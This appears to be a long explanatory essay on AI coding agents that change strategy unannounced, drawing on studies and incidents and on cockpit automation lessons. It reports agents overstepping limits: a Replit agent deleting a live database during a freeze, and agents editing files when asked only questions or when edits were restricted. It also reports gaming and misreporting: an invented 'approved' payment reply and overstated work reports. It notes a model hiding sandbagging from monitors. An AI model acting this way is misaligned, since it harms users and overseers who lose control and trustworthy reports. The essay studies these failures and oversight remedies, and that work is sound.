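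The discarded candidates give some idea of what is missing. In about 15 percent of them, roughly 2,060, the model had flagged the agent for an unrequested action to which the developer had not visibly objected. That is more than the roughly 1,640 episodes of exceeded scope that were kept. Some of those developers were probably pleased with the extra work, and others may not have noticed it. The model also tended to flag actions merely because they did not match its own expectations, so Tang and colleagues added the check.

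The labels don't record when an agent changed course or whether it told anyone. An agent that ignores a rule from its first step has broken a constraint without changing strategy. The agent that reformatted the presentation disclosed its change of scope, but only afterwards, in its reply. Of these figures, the 10.20 percent for exceeded scope therefore comes closest to measuring strategy change, while the 38.33 percent mostly measures a related failure.

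### Incidents on the public record

Wang and colleagues searched two databases of publicly reported AI incidents, which held 3,754 records in total, and kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people. They derived 12 types of failure from these, and an incident could belong to more than one. The most common, with 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

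Their example of "insufficient control" is a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's live database. The company's founder had put the agent under an explicit freeze and repeatedly told it to make no changes. After the deletion, the agent wrote, "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

The freeze existed only as an instruction, although it sounds like a mode. Wang and colleagues point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt reaches the agent in the same way as every other instruction and has the same standing. The freeze was part of $c_t$ in the loop, so it made deletion less likely without ruling it out. A permission setting that blocked changes to the live database would have prevented deletion whatever the model produced.

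The Replit case clearly shows a broken constraint, but it is weaker evidence of a strategy change because Wang and colleagues do not describe what the agent was doing just before the deletion. The agent told the founder about the deletion only after it was complete. Kiro is a better example of a strategy change, since fixing a bug does not normally involve deleting the environment the bug is in.

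Wang and colleagues divided the incidents by whether the user took part in each of the agent's contributions (453 incidents) or the agent worked by itself between check-ins (242). In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no time to stop it, and the agent was working by itself in 54 of them. But all 12 types of failure occurred at both levels of user involvement. Wang and colleagues conclude that what users can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model inside it.

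The collection covers much more than the AI agents discussed here, including companion chatbots, smart speakers, an image editor and a Tesla on Autopilot. Its counts don't measure how common each failure is, because they reflect what journalists reported and volunteers recorded. The search also missed an estimated 230 cases, based on a sample of 280 records it had passed over, 23 of which belonged in the collection.

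An unannounced change that does no harm is unlikely to become a public incident. The databases also do not record how many steps an agent took after the last human input, which is needed to count unannounced changes. The 695 incidents show that such changes can do serious damage, but provide no estimate of how often they happen.

### Questions that turn into edits

Researchers can also set up a situation and observe what agents do, without waiting for a complaint or a news story. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines overeagerness as taking surprising, sometimes reckless actions beyond what a reasonable user would expect, while still trying to achieve the user's goals. It differs from sabotage, in which the agent pursues its own goals.

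Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions and cut each one off partway through. Another language model then played the user and invented the results of the agent's commands, steering the session toward a situation in which the agent might overstep. They ran each session with three agents' models and three situations, for a total of 900 audits. They started from real sessions to keep the agents from suspecting a test. This seems to have worked, since a judge model found the continued sessions about as realistic as the originals, and only five of the 900 audits contained any sign of suspicion.

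AI agents sometimes switch from answering a question to altering code without being asked. In one test situation, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked how feasible something was, and the DeepSeek agent replied that it was feasible and that it had already implemented it.

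The rates depend on what counts as an edit. A person checked ten of these audits and disagreed with the judge on three, because the agent had changed only comments or documents, not the program's behavior. Weighted to match all 300 audits, the check suggests that the person would accept only about half of the judge's positive verdicts, though ten audits is a very small sample. Lim and Neo kept the stricter rule that any change to a file counts, and a user who only wanted an explanation might reasonably agree with them.

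In another situation, the agents could not edit a file. They got around the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, but they may have mistaken it for a fault. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against editing such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing this completely, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. Written constraints evidently help a lot, but how much depends on the model.

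About 70 percent of sessions got the lowest score on a general scale of overeagerness from 1 to 10, and all three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53. But Lim and Neo designed the situations to invite overstepping, so neither these scores nor the rates for particular behaviors carry over to everyday use. Their simulated users also exchanged at most three rounds of messages with the agent, too few to show slow drift like that in the vending business. The same DeepSeek model served as both judge and simulated user, which may have affected the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

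The judge examined every session whether or not the simulated user complained, so this method could also count changes that a user never noticed. Lim and Neo did not count them, because their judges recorded whether the agent had overstepped but not whether it had told the user. To measure unannounced strategy changes, a judge would have to note when the agent departed from the request or its plan, and when the user could first have known.

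## What users are told when an agent changes strategy

The owner of the online shop now has a payment test that passes no matter what the payment company would have replied. Whether the owner finds out depends on what the agent wrote about its work and how much of that the owner reads. A coding agent can leave four kinds of text in which it might report such a change.

| Text | Who writes it | When it reaches the user | How it can mislead |
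|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent, often together with the user, or the company that built the harness | Before the work starts | The agent can depart from it without updating it |
| Progress log | The harness lists the commands, and the agent writes notes and to-do lists | During the work | The commands come without reasons, and the notes can be wrong |
| Visible reasoning | The model, though users may get only a summary | During the work | It can leave out what led to a step |
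| Work report | The agent | When the work stops | It can claim too much or omit the change |

On an airliner, by contrast, the software that holds the active modes $m_t$ also drives the annunciator's text, so the display shows $g(m_t)$, where $g$ is a fixed rule. At Amsterdam the altimeter was wrong by about 2,000 feet, but the annunciator correctly showed the active mode, RETARD.

An agent has no stored strategy for a display to read out. Its work report is just one more output of the model:

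$$r \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_T)$$

Here $c_T$ is the text the agent has accumulated by the end of the task. It normally contains the steps the agent took, so the model has what it needs to report accurately, but nothing in the loop checks the report against those steps. The harness's list of commands and changed files is the closest thing to an annunciator, because an ordinary program writes it. The list would show the owner that the agent had edited the payment code, but not that the test had stopped checking payments.

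### Plans that agents need not follow

A plan is useful to a supervisor only if the agent follows it or says when it doesn't. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents keep to a plan in 21,120 attempts to fix bugs in real software projects. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

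Their compliance score combines three fractions:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

- $PPC$ is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out.
- $POC$ is the share of planned phases that it carried out in the right order.
- $PPF$ falls below 1 when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan.

In one example, an agent read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without testing it. It carried out two of the four phases, in the right order, and added nothing, so the fractions are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the score is about 0.63. A flaw in the measure is that an agent still gets credit for validating its patch when the test contains an invented reply.

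All four models in the study departed from the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easier bugs. The two DeepSeek models frequently left phases out or did them in a different order. Devstral-small followed the phases closely but added others. When told to patch before reproducing the bug, it tended to reproduce the bug first anyway. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations, which suggests that a plan loses influence as more text follows it.

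Some departures from the plan were sensible. On certain bugs, agents that followed the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing the patch to satisfy it. Without a plan, the same model skipped that phase and fixed the bug, although Liu and colleagues suspect it may have seen the solution in training. An agent should therefore be able to leave its plan, as long as it tells the user.

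These plans came from the harness, and the models were small or are now old. An agent might stick more closely to a plan it wrote itself, because that plan probably matches what the model tends to do anyway.

Many developers seem to assume that agents follow their plans. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. When reviewing finished work, several checked the plan instead of the code, as if the plan were an accurate record of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan". Developers also put a lot of effort into drafting plans with the agent, which makes sense only if they expect the agent to follow them.

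The sample was small and unusual. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers chose experienced, heavy users, and 12 of the 17 used agents every day. They think less experienced people would find supervision harder, which seems likely. The developers described their work in interviews, and nobody watched them do it. The study shows that competent professionals use the plan in this way, but not how many do.

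### Who watches the work

The developers rarely watched the agents work. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and the few who opened the logs skimmed them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. Reviewing the result may well be enough for such tasks. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how people supervise an agent that works for hours, when there is more reason to watch but also far more to read.

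The developers noticed trouble mainly through indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. One described agents that make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one, leaving the project inconsistent. The developer learned of this unannounced strategy change from the state of the project. Another developer found that redirecting an agent midway seldom worked, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

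Even people who read the progress notes can be misled. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that added four to-do files to a project's existing six, then reported that the number had risen from 6 to 14. When the user questioned this, the agent recounted, found 10, and corrected the project's progress file. A wrong count does little harm by itself, but agents that resume a long task rely on progress files to learn what earlier sessions did.

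### What visible reasoning can reveal

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. A change of approach could show up there before it takes effect. If the shop's agent had written that it could not reach the service and would therefore return "approved" itself, an owner reading along could have stopped it before it made the edit.

Many users never get to read an agent's reasoning. According to vendors' documentation from May 2026, compared in *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI supplied only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic could supply the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, which was the default for some models. A summary can easily omit the one sentence that mentioned a change of strategy.

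There is some evidence that a model's reasoning discloses influences that its answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports tests of open-weight models given misleading hints. Among the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, a monitor that read only the answer would have missed 55.4 percent. For two of the models it would have missed more than 90 percent, though cut-off outputs explain a little of this for one of them. In 11.8 percent of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

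Being swayed by a hint differs from changing method halfway through a long task, but if the pattern carries over, a user who reads only the work report will miss many changes that the agent mentioned in its reasoning.

The newest models may reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

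OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Such tests are weak evidence about whether an agent that invents a payment reply to finish a repair would mention the change in strategy, because that agent has no instruction to hide anything.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes a more relevant finding from OpenAI, that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". If a model can settle on a new method without writing anything down, its chain of thought may not show the change even when the model isn't trying to hide it.

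Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring depends on five conditions:

1. The model must write out its reasoning and need to do so for complex tasks.
2. People must be able to read it.
3. It must reflect how the model actually reached its decision.
4. The monitor must recognize harmful behavior when the reasoning expresses it.
5. The reasoning must help the monitor more than the agent's actions alone would.

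The last condition is the most doubtful for the payment test. A reviewer who read the changed code would see the invented reply and hardly need the reasoning. The reasoning would help most with changes that leave no obvious trace, such as a decision to stop looking for the cause of a fault.

No developer publishes measurements for all five conditions, though Davies and Bearman found at least one that had published something on each. They also report that Google DeepMind considers its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning is still legible. They say Anthropic has similar concerns about its most powerful models.

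Monitoring can still help. OpenAI has said that its system for checking chains of thought would probably have caught the agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, if it had been running. But companies use monitors to detect misbehavior, and an agent that swaps a payment service for a stand-in probably wouldn't set them off.

Even accurate reasoning may not match what the agent then does. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats the move from reasoning to action as an additional step with its own limits. A developer in the interview study guessed that agents are wrong about their own reasons 10 percent of the time and sound confident even then.

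Researchers have little direct evidence from long tasks, where strategy changes matter most. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) covers several uses of visible reasoning but leaves out long, multi-step tasks, because the models available for training could not complete them reliably. It is unclear how often an agent's reasoning would reveal a change of strategy in practice.

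### How accurate are work reports?

Yang and colleagues checked coding agents' work reports against the agents' own records. They drew 500 logged sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and commands, and another verified the judgments. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 percent), and 100 of those contained more than one such claim.

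The 95 percent Wilson interval for that share is about 33 to 42 percent. Yang and colleagues warn that the figure describes their sample and should not stand for all coding sessions. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to logging. The researchers also left claims unresolved when the records could not settle them, so the true share in this sample could be higher. The figure's main strength is that it doesn't depend on developers noticing anything.

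Yang and colleagues used a separate set of disputed cases to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. They started with 1,221 episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as misreported work, and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the error or corrected it. They could classify 339 claims.

| Problem | Claims | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3 |
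| Misreported an observation, such as a count or a test result | 45 | 13.3 |
| Gave a faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4 |
| Credited evidence to the wrong source, file or version | 28 | 8.3 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because some claims have more than one problem. They cover only claims that somebody caught, so hard-to-check claims are probably rarer in this set than in reports generally.

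Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the requested work never arrived. Another tried to fix a plugin that hung at startup. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the program that loads it, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next attempt. The agent could make the same mistake with the shop's payment test by reporting that payments worked.

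Few of these cases are clearly concealed strategy changes. An agent that miscounts its to-do files has not changed its method, and one that uploads to the wrong place may just have made a mistake. Yang and colleagues did not record whether the agent had changed course before making a false claim. Only 13 claims fall under misreported action history, the category closest to a false account of the agent's own conduct. Some strategy changes may fall under the much larger category of overstated success, for instance when an agent narrows a task and then reports the whole task as complete.

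Resolving a disputed claim took 4.29 further user turns on average, with a median of three. The recorded time for the agent's responses and commands averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57. Users were dissatisfied in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 18 percent in other sessions, although the broken software must account for some of that. This extra work and dissatisfaction arise only when a user catches the false claim. Nobody has measured the effects of false claims that users believed.

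### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that gives GPT-6 Astra a work report and the record of the work that preceded it. The program uses the kinds of error in the table as a guide to pick out claims it can check, then judges each against the record. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

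They scored both methods with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of bad claims that raise an alarm):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 averages the score for unfaithful claims with the score for faithful ones. FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06 percent, and the simple question reached 80.42 percent. Most claims are faithful and easy to pass, which raises both averages. On unfaithful claims alone, FaithDetector scored 88.91 percent and the simple question 67.92 percent.

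The published precision and recall imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims tested, or one in five, were unfaithful. FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of these and raised about 40 false alarms. The simple question missed nearly 200. In one false alarm, FaithDetector rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. It correctly flagged a description of a list as having "infinite scroll", because the list had a "Load more" button.

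The results are good, but the same research team defined the errors, labelled the claims and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes. Yang and colleagues also warn that training agents against an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

### Silence, falsehood and unread announcements

Suppose the shop's agent ends its work with one of three messages.

| Closing message | What goes wrong |
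|---|---|
| The payment test now passes. | The agent does not announce the change |
| The payment test passes, and payments to the live service work. | The announcement is false |
| The payment test passes. (Eleven paragraphs later) I replaced the service's reply with a fixed "approved". | The announcement is true, but the owner stops reading |

Let $a$ be the chance that an agent announces a change, $t$ the chance that the announcement is true, and $r$ the chance that the user reads and understands it. The chance that the user learns of the change from the agent is then

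$$a \cdot t \cdot r$$

On an airliner, $a$ and $t$ are close to 1 for mode changes, but pilots often do not take in what the annunciator shows. For agents, no study has measured any of the three for strategy changes.

Silent changes of strategy are probably the hardest to measure. Yang and colleagues marked claims that were false or unsupported, so a report containing only true statements would count as faithful even if it left out the most important change. The 37.24 percent figure therefore excludes silent changes, and most of the claims behind it may be unrelated to any change of strategy.

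A checker like FaithDetector has the same limitation, because it starts from the report and looks for support in the record. To find an omission, a program would have to start from the record and identify the steps the user needed to know about. A person can do this easily in the payment example, but a long session contains many small changes of method that no user would want to hear about.

False announcements are the best documented of these failures, and reviewers with the records can check them. Yang and colleagues suggest that a claim of success should name the version the agent tested, the test conditions and anything still unchecked. The plugin's agent could have reported that startup took 19 milliseconds with a stand-in and that it had not yet tested startup in the real program. It is unclear whether such reports would change what users do.

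Users can miss a true announcement because of the amount of text around it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce actions and text faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users have to approve the agent's actions and check its results while pursuing their own goal, and after many approval requests they stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues add that questions such as why an agent changed course can be "effectively unanswerable in practice", because the relevant details are spread across components that change or disappear.

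Theirs is a position paper that relies partly on the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote, so the two are not independent. The interviews do support the point about attention. Developers skimmed summaries and explanations, and many accepted passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One judged that an agent "did the right thing based on what it said". That checks whether the agent's actions match its own account, and an agent that openly replaced the payment service could pass such a check.

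A true announcement can also come too late. In Lim and Neo's audits, the DeepSeek agent that answered a feasibility question by writing the code was truthful about having done so. The user could still ask for the work to be undone, but had lost the chance to decide beforehand. Work reports always have this weakness because they arrive after the work has stopped.

Asking agents to disclose more would leave fewer changes unreported, but it would also lengthen the reports and make each disclosure easier to overlook. One sentence at the top of the report about the invented reply would help the shop's owner more than a list of every file the agent touched. But to write that sentence, the agent would have to recognize that the invented reply was the change that mattered, and an agent that thought it had repaired the test might not.

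## Which cockpit lessons hold for AI agents

Cockpit remedies assume a particular kind of system and a particular kind of supervisor. An AI agent and its user differ from both.

| | Airliner automation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | Modes that the manufacturer has listed | Listed settings, plus strategies that nobody has listed |
| The same situation twice | The same mode change | Perhaps a different next step |
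| Supervisor | A pilot trained on that aircraft | Anyone with an account |
| Time to review a change | Often seconds | Often minutes or days |
| Undoing a change | Possible while there is enough height and speed | Easy for edited code, sometimes impossible for deleted data or a sent payment |

The extra time helps only if the user can still undo the change. The owner of the online shop could discover the invented payment reply after a week and restore the old test in a minute. But if an agent deletes a database that has no backup, having a week to notice doesn't help the user recover it. A lesson about reviewing finished work may therefore apply to some of an agent's actions and not to others.

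### Making changes visible

An annunciator can show the active mode because the automation stores it. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) restates this lesson. One of its 14 heuristics is that a display should show the current mode, how the system works in it, what goals it serves, and when the system will switch to another.

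Jalaeian and colleagues drew the heuristics from 120 articles. Eight practitioners, and then thirteen others, used them to evaluate designs, and the researchers revised the text after each round of comments. This shows that practitioners could apply the heuristics, but nobody has yet tested whether systems that follow them surprise people less. The researchers call for evaluations in practice.

A harness can show everything the heuristic calls for when the change is a permission setting or a fallback to another model. It has no stored strategy to display, but it can report facts about what the agent did. Another heuristic is that displays should reveal when the automation is out of step with the world, even if the system cannot detect this itself. A harness could do a little of this for the shop by reporting that the payment test never connected to the payment service.

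An agent can also explain a change in words, which an autopilot cannot. Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, divide the design of such messages into what to communicate, when, and through which channel. Their scheme has three levels for the content, which the shop's agent could have covered in three sentences:

- **Current state:** The payment test now uses a fixed reply.
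- **Reasoning:** This computer cannot reach the payment service.
- **What follows:** The test will pass even if the payment company would refuse the charge.

The owner most needs the last sentence, but short work reports usually stop at the first. The scheme also separates single actions from short-term plans and overall goals. Replacing a reply looks like a single action, but it changes the test's purpose. Li and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three kinds of collaboration, including those with robots and self-driving cars, and present it as a conceptual foundation for later research. It gives designers a vocabulary rather than a tested design. The accuracy of an explanation in words is also limited by the model that writes it.

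Users can see every action an agent takes and still not know its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Such prompts show a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains to run.

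A program could watch for important changes and alert the user, but most of an agent's actions are unimportant, which makes good alerts hard to build. Take an invented example. An agent carries out 400 actions, and 4 of them are consequential changes. The program catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. The user can then expect

$$0.90 \times 4 = 3.6 \ \text{true alerts and}\ \ 0.05 \times 396 = 19.8 \ \text{false alerts}$$

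Only 3.6 of the 23.4 alerts, about 15 percent, are worth reading. This is far better than reading all 400 actions, of which 1 percent matter. But the user still reads five or six false alerts for each true one, and may well start to skip alerts.

Catching all four changes would raise the useful share of alerts only to 17 percent. Reducing false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent of unimportant actions would raise it to 48 percent. When changes are rare, designers gain much more from avoiding false alarms than from catching the last few changes, unless a missed change would be disastrous.

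### Learning what to expect

Airlines train pilots on a fixed set of transitions that work the same way every time, yet the Boeing 737 studies found large gaps in pilots' knowledge of them. Users of AI agents usually have no such training and no fixed set of transitions to study. A user could learn from Lim and Neo's audits that some agents often edit files when asked only a question, but couldn't tell from them whether this will happen in the next session.

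*Configuration Work* (2025) applies Sarter's term automation surprise to moments when language models defied the expectations of people using them at work. These moments still surprised participants after repeated use, and participants did not feel that their effort was turning into expertise. Pilots do improve with experience on at least some points, as the 737 experiment showed.

Users can still learn which kinds of failure to expect. Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not test, training in how to tell fluent output from correct output and what to examine first. Agents often break explicit constraints and overstate their success, so users could start by checking for those two failures. The training would prepare users to check the agent's work, as pilots check the annunciator when they expect a change, but it would not tell them when a change is coming.

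Developers also put effort into teaching the agent. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own tasks with their usual coding agents for about 40 minutes. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent, and the researchers used these diagrams to revise Sheridan's five stages of supervisory control.

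The seven stages in Park and colleagues' version are planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand and updating assets. The assets are reusable guidance, such as written instructions that the agent reads on later tasks. In Sheridan's sequence, teaching, such as a pilot programming the flight management system, comes before monitoring. Park and colleagues place it after reviewing, which suggests that developers do much of their teaching by correcting what the agent has done.

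The researchers also applied the framework to developers' discussions on Reddit. Developers coped with supervision by planning more, delegating some of the supervision to other agents and writing reusable guidance. The study describes how people supervise agents, but nobody has tested whether following the framework improves results. Participants also saw Sheridan's stages before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the two accounts look more alike than they are.

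### Asking first

Management by consent suits an agent better than an aircraft in one respect, because a coding agent usually loses only a few minutes by waiting for an answer. The agent can also put its question in plain language and offer alternatives. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that agents check in with users more often as tasks get more complex.

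But users have to recognize a bad proposal, as pilots had to in Olson and Sarter's experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 American adults who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

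Some participants approved or refused every action. Others saw only the actions that a language model had not already allowed. The rest wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve everything | Model decides what to ask | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
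| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions that came up, compared with 40 percent among people who approved everything by hand. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, 133 had a participant's approval.

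It is unclear why the rules made people more lenient. Perhaps after writing "ask", they felt they had already taken precautions. Yan also added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, which slightly weakens the comparison. And an unrequested action can be welcome, since all 31 people who were asked, because of their rules, about calling the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it.

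The content of the request matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) studies cases in which each step looks harmless. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and nothing in this final request reveals the problem.

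Researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media, divided them among four kinds of approval prompt, and gave each person 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
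| Those details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organizing the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the 95 percent interval includes no effect. The adjusted difference from the log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The consequence statement did not help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with either prompt. Even with the consequence statement, about a quarter of the volunteers' decisions on bad requests were wrong. For the shop, a consequence statement would say that the test would no longer contact the payment company.

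Users may think more carefully about a proposed approach than about a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of individual permission requests but reject 39 percent of plans. Rejecting a plan may be a normal way of refining it, so the gap does not prove that people review plans well. It still suggests that an agent should ask separately before adopting a new strategy, and that users would sometimes refuse.

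After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An agent that cannot run one command may look for another way to the same end, so a refusal can itself cause a change of strategy. They also recommend showing whether an action can be undone, and separating what an agent may technically do from what the user meant it to do.

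### Asking only when it matters

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions how often to ask. The 21 software engineers who answered their survey did not want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred an agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Developers can give Hedwig hard constraints, such as never writing to a certain folder, and an ordinary program enforces these whatever the model proposes. For everything else, the program calculates a score from 13 features of the proposed action, including its size, how much else it could affect and how often the developer has refused similar actions:

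$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{13}x_{13})}}$$

Here each $x$ is a feature and each $w$ is a weight that changes slightly after every decision. In the researchers' demonstration, an action scoring above 0.90 went ahead silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a note for later review, and one below 0.20 required the developer's approval.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. They trained one copy on invented decisions by a cautious developer and another on invented decisions by a permissive one. A separate language model judged that the cautious developer would have wanted to review 4 of the 11 changes. Hedwig asked about all 4, plus 2 others. Claude Code, given the cautious developer's preferences in an instruction file, asked about only 2 of the 4. For the permissive developer, the judging model rated no questions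 as necessary. Claude Code asked none, but Hedwig asked 4.

This agrees with the Replit case, where a written freeze also failed, but it is weak evidence. The researchers ran each condition once, gave Hedwig a history of decisions that Claude Code lacked, and did not test it with real users. The program also does not account for whether a change can be undone, which is probably the most important factor in deciding whether to ask first.

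An agent that learns from approvals may mistake fatigue for trust and check in less and less often. Hedwig takes an approval rate of at least 90 percent as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

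Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing many of them. The Singapore Consensus report notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to provoke it deliberately. In 80 of the 290 file incidents, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, sometimes by switching on a setting known as "YOLO mode". According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often.

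Mitchell and colleagues think that the damage goes deeper than tired clicking. Their argument has four steps:

1. Good oversight takes attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work itself.
2. People who delegate the work to agents practice these abilities less, so the abilities decline.
3. As their judgment declines, people approve plans and explanations because they sound fluent.
4. Companies may use those approvals to train or evaluate agents, which then become better at winning approval, for example with confident summaries that leave out complications.

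The second step extends psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that industrial automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues summarize their conclusion as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The best evidence of fatigue comes from an Anthropic coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

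Approving the prompt did not run the command, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little reason to be careful. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been people who clicked quickly from the start. More importantly, fatigue cannot explain most of the misses. Testers let through about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on, so most testers were apparently not reading the prompts closely by then.

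An experiment run within single sessions also cannot test whether people lose skills over months. For that, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other uses of AI, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call that evidence initial. No study they describe followed people over months to see whether they got worse at supervising agents. However, the Singapore Consensus report says that Anthropic's experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, which could mean they have learned when to step in.

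Mitchell and colleagues expect critics to say that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorize, often while a plan is still unfolding. They argue that better tools would not solve the problem, because people must still read the explanations with judgment that the agents may have weakened. They also reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, because it assumes advances that nobody has demonstrated.

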